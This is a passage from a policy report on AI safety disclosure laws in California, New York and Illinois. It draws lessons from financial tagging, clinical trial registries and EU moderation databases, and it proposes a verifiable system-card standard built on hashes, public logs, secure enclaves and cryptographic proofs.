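A more charitable explanation is that SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so any sensible lawyer would advise leaving out promises the company might need to revise. A separate voluntary policy lets the company set more ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it falls short. If Anthropic had been forced to choose one document, it might have kept the thin SB 53 framework.

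Anthropic's staff have defended the end of the pause commitment in similar terms. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a costly slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

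Both explanations could be true, and both leave outsiders with the same problem. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's conduct with the detailed policy, but a mismatch may have no legal consequences. A breach of the compliance framework would have consequences, but that framework commits the company to less. SB 53 partly remedies this by also prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That could cover a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy, unless the company made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

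Combining the documents would not have preserved the pause commitment, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its legal framework as long as the framework still covers the required topics and the developer publishes a justification.

### How much should the law prescribe?

California's legislators deliberately left the substance of SB 53's disclosures to developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for the disclosures. SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

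Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued that this flexibility may be a strength. By Gallagher's account, he thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. The virology tests in OpenAI's reports support his view. A law written in early 2025 might have required the single-answer version, which did not show the progress between o1 and o3, and developers might still be using it.

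Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the standards they must follow. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

Ball's argument is more convincing for safety thresholds than for the form of a disclosure. The best test for biological risk may change every year, but readers will still need to know which model snapshot a company tested, when, and with how many questions. A state could require developers to disclose those facts without prescribing how to make a model safe.

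*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends flexible laws if governments check what companies tell them. The researchers warn that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims.

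The study identifies several choices that California must now make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It advises the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Two people who worked on the study have since moved to companies that SB 53 affects. Ball, an adviser to the study, is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is at Anthropic. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the California office that receives the incident reports, so he may be able to put some of the advice into practice.

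The state laws are still weak on verification. California's SB 53 creates no routine inspections of developers' records, and officials see mainly the reports and summaries that companies send them. The law firm Akerman concludes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to having one, through its audits.

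### Who can enforce the rules

An outsider who finds a violation can publish it or complain to the state, but can't sue under these laws. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing document, a misleading statement or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour. Publicity may deter such companies more than the fine.

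Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports, but these penalties apply only to large ones. In Europe, the AI Office gained power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026.

Employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice a violation. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report one to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Illinois's SB 315 may also protect disclosures to journalists. METR notes that the bill's ban on retaliation against employees who disclose a violation in good faith doesn't limit who may receive the information.

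Federal law could change all of this. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed federal oversight of frontier AI in a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would create a public federal register of large developers. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

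When the Carnegie study appeared on 10 November, California was still implementing SB 53 and the federal government was debating what to do. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits, but Congress could remove that condition by overriding the state law.

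## What have structured disclosure rules achieved in finance, medicine and online platforms?

Illinois will require machine-readable summaries from AI developers, but the law doesn't list the fields they must contain. Other industries already work under much more detailed rules, and researchers have had years to study the results. US companies must tag the figures in their accounts so that software can read them, and drug companies must enter many of their clinical trials in a public registry. In the EU, online platforms must send a record to a public database whenever they remove or restrict something a user has posted.

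### Tagged company accounts

Companies whose shares trade on US markets file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in an online archive called EDGAR. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC began requiring these companies, largest first, to submit their financial statements in a tagged format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language).

Companies do the tagging themselves, as Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) explain in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*. The SEC provides a dictionary, which began with more than 15,000 standard items, and the company matches each figure in its accounts to one of them. For example, a figure in a table might become a record with the item "revenue", the year 2025 and the amount in dollars.

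Companies made many mistakes at first. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a study that compared the earliest tagged filings with the published accounts and found errors in about a quarter of the filings, with an average of seven errors per filing. In 2010 the industry group XBRL US ran an automated check on about 3,400 filings and found 18,695 mistakes, according to the finance magazine CFO. That is just over 1% of the 1.6 million tagged facts, or five or six mistakes per filing. The program could detect only some types of error, so the true number was higher. However, checking 1.6 million figures this way was possible only because they were tagged.

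Custom tags have been harder to deal with than errors. Software that compares companies won't recognise a tag that a company has created itself. The SEC allows custom tags only when the dictionary has no appropriate item, but Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a study of early filings in which 40% of the custom tags duplicated a standard one.

The problem has barely shrunk since. XBRL US (2025) reports that custom tags made up 17% of the total in 2024, down from 18% in 2023. The SEC staff analysis *U.S. GAAP* (2024) also gives a rate of 18% for 2017, although the staff have since slightly changed which tags they count.

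Companies sometimes have unusual items that justify custom tags. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* found that about 96% of the companies that had created more than half of their tags themselves were smaller companies, which often invented a tag when a standard one was available. The larger companies generally had good reasons for their custom tags. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies used fewer of them after the SEC scrutinised their filings.

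The SEC hoped that tagging would help investors find and compare information. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this with a database of 47 million trade orders from 982 investment institutions. Large institutions often had their own software for extracting figures from accounts. Small ones were less likely to have such software or the staff to copy figures by hand, so they should have gained more if tagging helped.

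Bhattacharya and colleagues compared how small and large institutions traded around annual reports before and after companies adopted XBRL tagging. Small institutions' responsiveness to the reports and their stock picking both improved relative to those of large institutions, and they tended to benefit more when the reports were complex. As a check, the researchers repeated the tests around earnings announcements, where tagged annual reports should have had little effect, and the results supported their conclusion.

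Individual investors may not have benefited, at least initially. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite earlier research in which the information gap between individuals and institutions widened after the change. Using the data required software and enough accounting knowledge to notice errors.

Tagging also affected what companies disclosed. In *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, Blankespoor (2019) compared companies that had to tag their footnotes in detail with similar companies that didn't yet have to. She found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once the requirement applied to them, even though tagging made the numbers easier to find.

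The dispute over costs has centred on small companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016) describes a bill to exempt small companies from XBRL filing, which the House of Representatives passed in February 2016 and the White House threatened to veto. Supporters argued that XBRL's costs exceeded its benefits for small, innovative companies. Opponents replied that these companies had been filing since 2011 and already knew how, and that stopping could make it more expensive to raise money. If the opponents were right, much of the cost comes in the first few years, so exempting companies after that saves relatively little.

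In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, a format that puts machine-readable tags inside the web page that people read. Companies no longer need separate files for people and software, so the two are less likely to receive different information. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* summarises research finding that share prices reflected information faster after the change.

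### Registered clinical trials

Medical researchers who measure 20 outcomes may find that a drug appears to improve one of them by chance. If the published article presents that outcome as the main one, readers will think the drug works. Trial registration makes this easier to detect because researchers have to name their main outcome before they know the results.

The US government launched its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000 and added results in 2008. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* sets out the deadlines under a 2007 law and a 2016 rule. Those responsible for a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they collect the last data on the main outcome. By July 2024 the site had more than 500,000 studies, but *The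 importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law doesn't cover most of them. It exempts early safety trials and purely observational studies, for instance.

ClinicalTrials.gov gives each study a permanent number beginning with "NCT" and keeps the earlier versions of its record. Suppose researchers register a heart drug trial with "heart attacks within one year" as the main outcome, but their article reports "chest pain at six months" instead. A reader can look up the trial number, open the version from before the trial began and see the switch. If the researchers also changed the registry entry after seeing the data, the history shows the date of the change.

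*COMPare*, by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The team compared the outcomes reported in each article with those in the published protocol or registry entry. They found 58 misreported trials, sent the journals a correction letter for each, and published their coding sheets so that others could check the work.

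Some replies defended the changes. *COMPare* quotes one saying that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be wrong. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the reporting guidelines that all five journals had endorsed allow researchers to change an outcome after a trial begins, as long as they declare the change in the article.

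Registry results and journal articles can also disagree. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined late-stage trials that high-impact journals published between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result differed from the registry. Readers who consult only one of the two sources will therefore often have a different figure from those who consult the other, though a discrepancy may be trivial and doesn't necessarily make the article misleading.

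Whether researchers report results at all varies enormously from one group of trials to another.

| Trials | Share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric drugs, trials before the 2007 law applied | 10% (10 of 101) |
| Neuropsychiatric drugs, trials under the law | 100% (41 of 41) |
| A mixed sample of 243 studies | 30% |
| Trials by 30 UK universities that were due to report by October 2020 | About 10% |

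The first two rows come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, which studied trials of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2005 and 2014. Misleading publication also became less common. Of 29 trials without a positive result before the law, ten went unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. Under the law, all six such trials were published, one of them misleadingly, though six is a very small sample.

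Fear of fines probably doesn't explain the perfect score. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA couldn't enforce the duty until the 2016 rule, which allowed fines. But these companies were asking the FDA to approve their drugs, so they had a strong reason to comply.

Researchers without a legal duty had much less reason to report results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials without results more than a year after completion, and the tracker it used listed only four of them as subject to the US law. The true number was probably higher, because a court had recently extended the law to older trials. The 30% in the table, from *FDAAA legislation is working*, also includes many studies that the law didn't cover. The registry still helps when researchers don't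 report, because outsiders can see that a registered trial's results are missing and ask for them.

### A database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. They must also send the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database that opened in September 2023. The European Commission has counted 3.7 billion statements in one 180-day period.

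A statement has fields for the type of content, the restriction, the reason, and any use of automation. It doesn't include the content itself, so an outsider can't judge whether the platform made the right decision. The European Commission publishes the statements in daily files, each with a hash, and its *General FAQ* explains how to use the hash to check a download.

Much of the information in the early statements was useless. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Only eight of the 33 fields were always mandatory, and platforms left the optional link to the relevant rule or law empty 99.9% of the time. Some completed fields contained stock text, which a check for empty fields would not catch. Platforms had to describe the facts behind each decision, but Google Shopping used the same text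 in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its own that it had acted on its own investigations. Facebook gave one reason for every breach of its terms, "a violation of sections 3.2 of our terms of service".

Platforms also used the categories differently. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Pinterest and LinkedIn classified all of their moderated content as "other", although the database had categories for text, images and video. X made the very implausible claim that 99.8% of its items were synthetic media, the category for material such as AI-generated images.

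The Act also requires platforms to publish regular reports with totals, which researchers can compare with the database. X reported 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days but submitted only about 466,000 statements to the database in the 100-day period, which partly overlapped with those 54 days. X attributed 74% of its actions on user accounts to automated systems in its report, but marked every decision in the database as made without automation.

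Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, made similar comparisons for Instagram. Instagram gave 18.0 million account terminations in its third report, while the database had 12.6 million. For the next report, Instagram gave 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million, so readers can't correct the figures by a fixed factor. Instagram's categories also changed between reports. Its first report had no category for spam, but its second classed 29.6 million of 37 million content removals as spam. Instagram later merged its categories for drugs and firearms into a broader one, so it no longer gave separate figures for either.

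The Commission responded with common templates for the reports, starting with the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the new reports with 630 million statements from the same six months. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content or accounts that broke its terms.

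| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's figures for advertisements nearly match in the two sources, while those for other content differ by a factor of more than 170. This looks more like a difference in how YouTube collects or counts the two kinds of action than like random error, but the data can't confirm it. Trujillo and colleagues stress that they can't tell which source is more accurate. Outsiders also wouldn't know if a platform left an action out of both.

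The templates didn't prevent basic formatting errors either. YouTube entered a link to a PDF where its user numbers should have been. The Commission wanted the accuracy of automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country. Snapchat at least explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Trujillo and colleagues recommend software that checks each report before publication, clearer definitions, and controlled ways for platforms to provide alternatives when they can't supply the required data.

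Such software would catch a link in a field for numbers, but spotting some problems requires a person who understands the subject. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. Recall normally means the share of violations that a system catches. If YouTube used that definition, its system missed almost all violations, and its accuracy was high only because most posts break no rules. YouTube may have calculated recall differently, but a reader can't tell from the number.

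It is also unclear how long the files will stay available. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), they stay online for 18 months before moving to internal storage, but the Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives five years. In practice, the Commission's download page still included files from the first day when it listed 1,052 files, nearly three years' worth. Researchers who need the early data would probably be safer saving it now.

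### What AI developers could borrow

Tagged accounts depend on definitions that accountants settled long before XBRL existed. Revenue means roughly the same thing in different companies' accounts, and licensed auditors check the figures against contracts and bank records. By contrast, AI developers have no shared definition of a "harmful request", and Illinois will not license its AI auditors.

Some facts about a test, such as its date, the model snapshot and the number of questions, mean the same thing at every company, and existing AI schemas such as Every Eval Ever already have fields for them. The tests themselves would often need custom tags. US companies use custom tags for about one item in six in financial filings, despite having thousands of standard ones, so AI developers would probably need far more. Custom tags reduce comparability less if developers define them and also report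 a few tests that their competitors use.

Illinois doesn't define its "machine-readable" requirement, so a developer could satisfy it as poorly as YouTube satisfied the EU's, with a link to a PDF. Checking AI developers' disclosures would be easier than checking platforms', though, because only a few companies build frontier models and each publishes perhaps a dozen system cards a year. A small team could read every file as well as run software on it. Comparing two accounts of the same events would be harder, since US states keep developers' incident reports confidential, unlike federal reports of vehicle crashes.

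AI developers could copy trial registration by listing the tests they plan to run on a model before they run them. Outsiders would then notice if a result never appeared. Safety frameworks that contain a specific limit, such as xAI's 50% limit on lying, already work a little like a trial plan.

But a clinical trial may follow one plan for years, while AI developers change their tests with almost every model, often for good reasons. The rule Goldacre and colleagues applied to trials would still suit AI, since it lets researchers change their outcome measures if they declare the change. A developer could keep the original list public and mark each test it dropped or replaced, with the date and reason. Readers could then judge whether the developer had dropped a test because every model passed or because its newest model failed.

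## What would a checkable disclosure standard require?

Clinical trial registers give each trial a permanent number and preserve past versions of its record. Few AI system cards have these features, but published proposals already contain most of the parts of a comparable system. A standard combining those parts would require developers to publish a short file of structured facts with each card, keep every version online, and preserve enough evidence for someone else to check the results.

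### The parts of the standard

Mamirov and colleagues suggest a core of 20 to 30 fields that developers would complete for every high-impact model. These would include the model's intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would publish the fields as JSON alongside the usual PDF or web page. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have also called for a minimum set of fields.

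*A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, an undated forum post, would require developers to back every performance claim with the dataset version, the exact version of the test script, and a hash from the run. They would also have to describe at least three unsafe uses, with reasons, and at least one situation in which the model does worse than a baseline. The post is a rough draft, but developers would find it difficult to meet these requirements with generalities.

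The full standard would have seven parts:

| Part | What the developer would publish | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | A fixed name and a hash of the model's weights | Research on secure hardware and cryptographic proofs |
| Core fields | 20 to 30 facts about the model, as JSON | Mamirov and colleagues |
| Explained gaps | "Not tested" or "withheld, because" | The AI Research Center, for withheld evidence |
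| Permanent addresses | A separate link for each version of the card | ClinicalTrials.gov |
| List of changes | The old value, new value, date and reason, in a form software can read | The *Sketched Proposal*, and Anthropic's most detailed changelog entries |
| Evidence | The test log, or a stated substitute | Batzner and colleagues for logs, McCaslin and colleagues for an independent body's statement |
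| Responsible person | A name and signature | Company accounts |

A hash of the weights would settle many arguments about names, including the one over Google's Deep Think update. But weights are only part of a product. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes an identifier that also covers the hidden instructions, number formats and rules for choosing each word. Changing any of these would produce a new identifier, even if the developer kept the same product name.

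A blank field can mean that the developer didn't run a test, ran it and disliked the result, or forgot to fill in the form. The "withheld" and "not tested" values would make the developer choose. These three entries are invented:

```json
[
  {"test": "Public Misuse Test 2", "status": "reported",
   "refused": 490, "requests": 500, "log_hash": "9f2c..."},
  {"test": "Laboratory Protocols 1", "status": "withheld",
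   "reason": "questions describe hazardous methods",
   "seen_by": "independent auditor"},
  {"test": "Child Safety 3", "status": "not_tested",
   "reason": "no consumer product planned"}
]
```

A school could search for models with a reported child-safety test and skip any model without one. A developer could still misuse the label "withheld", but anyone could count how often each company uses it and compare the reasons they give.

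The idea of naming a responsible person comes from finance. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports personally. An equivalent signature on a system card would give one senior employee a strong reason to ask how the staff obtained the results, though it wouldn't make those results more accurate.

### Publishing a hash before the file

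A hash can show that two copies of a file match, and it also lets a developer commit to a file without showing it to anyone. The developer publishes the hash first and reveals the file later. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the developer can't substitute a more flattering version in the meantime.

Suppose a developer finishes a test on 3 June 2026 and launches the model that day, claiming it refused 490 of 500 harmful requests. A year later, an auditor wants to check the claim.

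1. The developer saves one file with the requests, answers, grades, grading instructions, settings and the hash of the snapshot.
2. It adds a long random string to the file and computes the hash.
3. It publishes the hash in the system card and in a public log that another organisation runs.
4. In June 2027, it gives the auditor the complete file, including the random string.
5. The auditor computes the hash, compares it with the published one and recounts the refusals.

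The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the file contained only a yes or no for each of 33 questions, there would be 2³³ possible files, or about 8.6 billion. A single graphics card could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matched.

If the two hashes match, the auditor knows the file existed in exactly this form at launch. If the file contains only 470 refusals, the developer published a false figure. The developer has to archive the original file, because saving it again in another format could cause a mismatch. Someone outside the company also has to date the hash, since the company could backdate a page on its own website.

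| Question | Does the matching hash answer it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the log changed since launch? | No change since the outside organisation recorded the hash | – |
| Does the log support the 98% refusal rate? | Only once the auditor recounts it | The grading instructions |
| Did the named snapshot write the answers? | No | Rerunning some requests, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof |
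| Did the developer run the test more than once? | No | A public test plan with a hash for every run |
| Was it a good test of misuse? | No | Review by experts |

The developer could have written all 500 answers by hand, and the hash would still match. It could also have run the test ten times and published only the best log. If the model's true refusal rate is 96% and the runs are independent, the best of ten would typically be about 97.3%, so the developer could gain more than a percentage point without falsifying anything. Publishing the test plan before testing starts, as medical researchers do, would make the nine unreported runs easier to notice.

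If an auditor doesn't have permission to read all 500 requests, the developer can hash each entry separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until only one hash remains. The developer publishes only this final hash of the structure, which is called a *Merkle tree*. To reveal one entry, it supplies the entry and nine other hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the published hash. The other 499 entries stay secret. If 25 of the 500 entries were false and the auditor could recognize a false one by reading it, a random sample of 60 would catch at least one about 96% of the time.

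### A public log of versions

People can add entries to an append-only log but can't remove any without others noticing. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

In the simplest log, each new entry contains the hashes of the new document and the previous entry. If the operator deletes entry five, it must also change every later entry. Anyone who saved the hash of entry eight before the deletion can see that it no longer matches. Larger logs use Merkle trees so that people can check this without downloading the whole log.

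If Anthropic had recorded both versions of its Fable 5 card in such a log, a reader in 2027 could see that a version dated 9 June 2026 existed and check whether a saved copy was genuine. The log holds only hashes, so the reader would still need the saved copy. The permanent addresses would supply the documents, and the log would show if one later changed or disappeared.

An operator could show different lists to different people, so several organisations need to save the latest hash and compare their copies. A log also can't show that a developer recorded everything, because an unrecorded test leaves no gap.

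### Testing inside secure hardware

A hash does not show whether the named model produced the answers. Some processors can help by running a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment* or enclave, that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor then produces an attestation, which is a statement of which program it ran, signed with a key that never leaves the chip.

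Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other to use one:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that runs the test.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and signs a statement identifying it, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions and code. Neither side can read the other's files.
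4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.
5. The statement goes into a public log.

Customers can later use the model inside another enclave, which confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This would prevent a developer from testing one model and selling another.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At those prices, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 in the enclave, an amount any company could afford, compared with $0.60 on the graphics chip. The delay is a bigger problem, because the enclave would take more than three days to do what the graphics chip does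 in about 40 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips with built-in security to reduce the cost to about five times that of ordinary use.

The model had to be compressed to fit in limited memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but their scores still differ. A developer that tested a compressed copy would have to say so in the snapshot field.

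*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves to produce pieces of a model card. A script measures one property, such as accuracy on a test set, and the enclave signs a JSON fragment containing the result and the hashes of the model and test data. The fragments fit into Hugging Face's existing metadata, so software can check the signatures and combine the fragments into one card. For a model that classifies film reviews, the accuracy test took 109 minutes, and hashing and signing added 0.14 seconds.

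*Laminator*'s highest overhead for an accuracy test, 0.35%, measures something different from the doubled cost in *Attestable Audits*. Duddu and colleagues counted only the hashing and signing, and assumed that the developer was already working inside an enclave. Their largest model also had only 14.7 million parameters, while today's language models have billions.

Both methods require trust in the company that made the hardware, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but the weights and questions would leak if any one chip were broken into. The signature also covers only what the program did, so if the grading script contains a mistake, the enclave will sign the wrong score.

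### Proving a result with mathematics

With cryptographic proofs, readers don't have to trust a chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a model whose weights have a given hash gave certain answers to certain questions, without revealing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply this to a test score. The developer converts the model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and creates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. It runs the test as usual, then computes a proof for each answer and publishes the proofs with the score. A customer who suspects that the developer has switched models can later challenge it to prove that the same weights produced a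 particular reply.

The proofs take much longer to produce than the answers, but they can be produced later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". A customer gets the answer immediately and the proof minutes or hours later, or only if someone challenges the answer.

The developer also has to decide how much to reveal. If it publishes a proof for every answer, outsiders can look for problems that the test's designers never considered, such as face recognition that works better on white men. Publishing only one combined proof of the total score keeps rivals from training a copycat model on the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from searching them for bias.

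South and colleagues worked with small models, but proofs for larger ones have quickly become less demanding to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that it produced each response. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* described a system that proves a whole reply from an open model.

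| System | Largest model in the tests described | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | 8 billion parameters | 48 times a graphics chip's price per token | Trust in the hardware maker |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | Checks one token of the reply by default |
| Sable | 33 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | Suits only models with public weights |

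*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead, and Solberg describes its default setting. That setting matters for a safety test because a proof about one token (a word fragment) is little evidence of whether a long answer was harmful. FlashProve can also check every token, but with a looser criterion.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a 500-request test would cost about $32. They would take up about 66 gigabytes, and checking them on a single processor core would take more than two and a half hours. That is practical for an auditor but not for a customer with a phone. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

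Sable and FlashProve both prove the computations of a slightly altered version of a model. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences depend on the hardware and batch size. Both systems replace this with whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, so the substitution may not affect test scores much. But a developer's proof for the whole-number version would prove nothing about the version its customers use.

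Song made this objection and built FlashProve-Next to answer it. The system checks random samples of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding, so it has to tolerate some misconduct. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The defaults can still catch a provider that routes a whole request to a cheaper model, which is probably the more common temptation.

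For the next few years, secure hardware seems more realistic for closed frontier models, and proofs for open ones. A developer could start without either by publishing hashes of its test logs now, at almost no cost.

### Who would see what

Some evidence is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, so the standard needs several levels of access.

| Reader | Material | Reason for the limit |
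|---|---|---|
| The public | Core fields, scores, counts, reasons for gaps, hashes and all versions of the card | Anyone could misuse the rest |
| Vetted researchers | Samples of questions and answers, raw chains of thought and some details of the model's design | Rivals could copy the model |
| Auditors | Full logs, internal results and unredacted documents | The contract protects the developer's secrets |
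| Regulators | Everything the auditor saw, and incident reports | Public-records exemptions |

The second level follows Davies and Bearman's proposal for access to raw reasoning. For deeper checks, they suggest evaluators who work inside the company or an Independent Verification Organization. The third level resembles what Illinois will give its auditors.

Published hashes let people with different levels of access check that they are referring to the same file. A customer who will never see the test log can see its hash, and the auditor can confirm having read the file with that hash. If the developer later gives the regulator a different file, its hash won't match the published one. The public summary should therefore list the hash of every file the auditor relied on, which takes a line or two per file.

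Auditors can lose access to a snapshot because developers withdraw old models from sale. An auditor who wants to rerun 20 requests after a year needs the original weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, these take up about 800 gigabytes at the usual precision, which would cost around $16 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Keeping the software that runs the model working would cost more.

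### Who would do the checking?

Miles Brundage, who had criticised OpenAI over o3-pro, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants independent audits to become normal for frontier developers. AVERI develops methods and standards for audits but leaves the audits to others. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with a large group of researchers, defines four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use these levels to judge how far to rely on an audit, since "independently audited" could otherwise describe either a week of interviews or a year inside the company.

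*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to model weights. The program covered technical methods, including enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

Independent evaluation is harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This slightly overstates the case, since the UK's AI Security Institute has tested several frontier models. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income wouldn't depend on the companies they judge.

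Someone would still have to decide whom to accredit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI disasters. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while people questioned both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Signed test results would help with the doubts about independence, because a sceptic who distrusts an evaluator's politics could still check that the stated test ran on the stated model, though not that the evaluator chose a fair test.

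Official standards bodies have worked mostly on how companies manage AI, and less on what they publish:

- **NIST**, the US standards institute, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts that other standards bodies can develop, and chose the documentation of models and datasets as one of the first subjects.
- **ISO**, the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 with its partner IEC. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and companies can obtain a certificate of compliance. A 2025 companion sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates.
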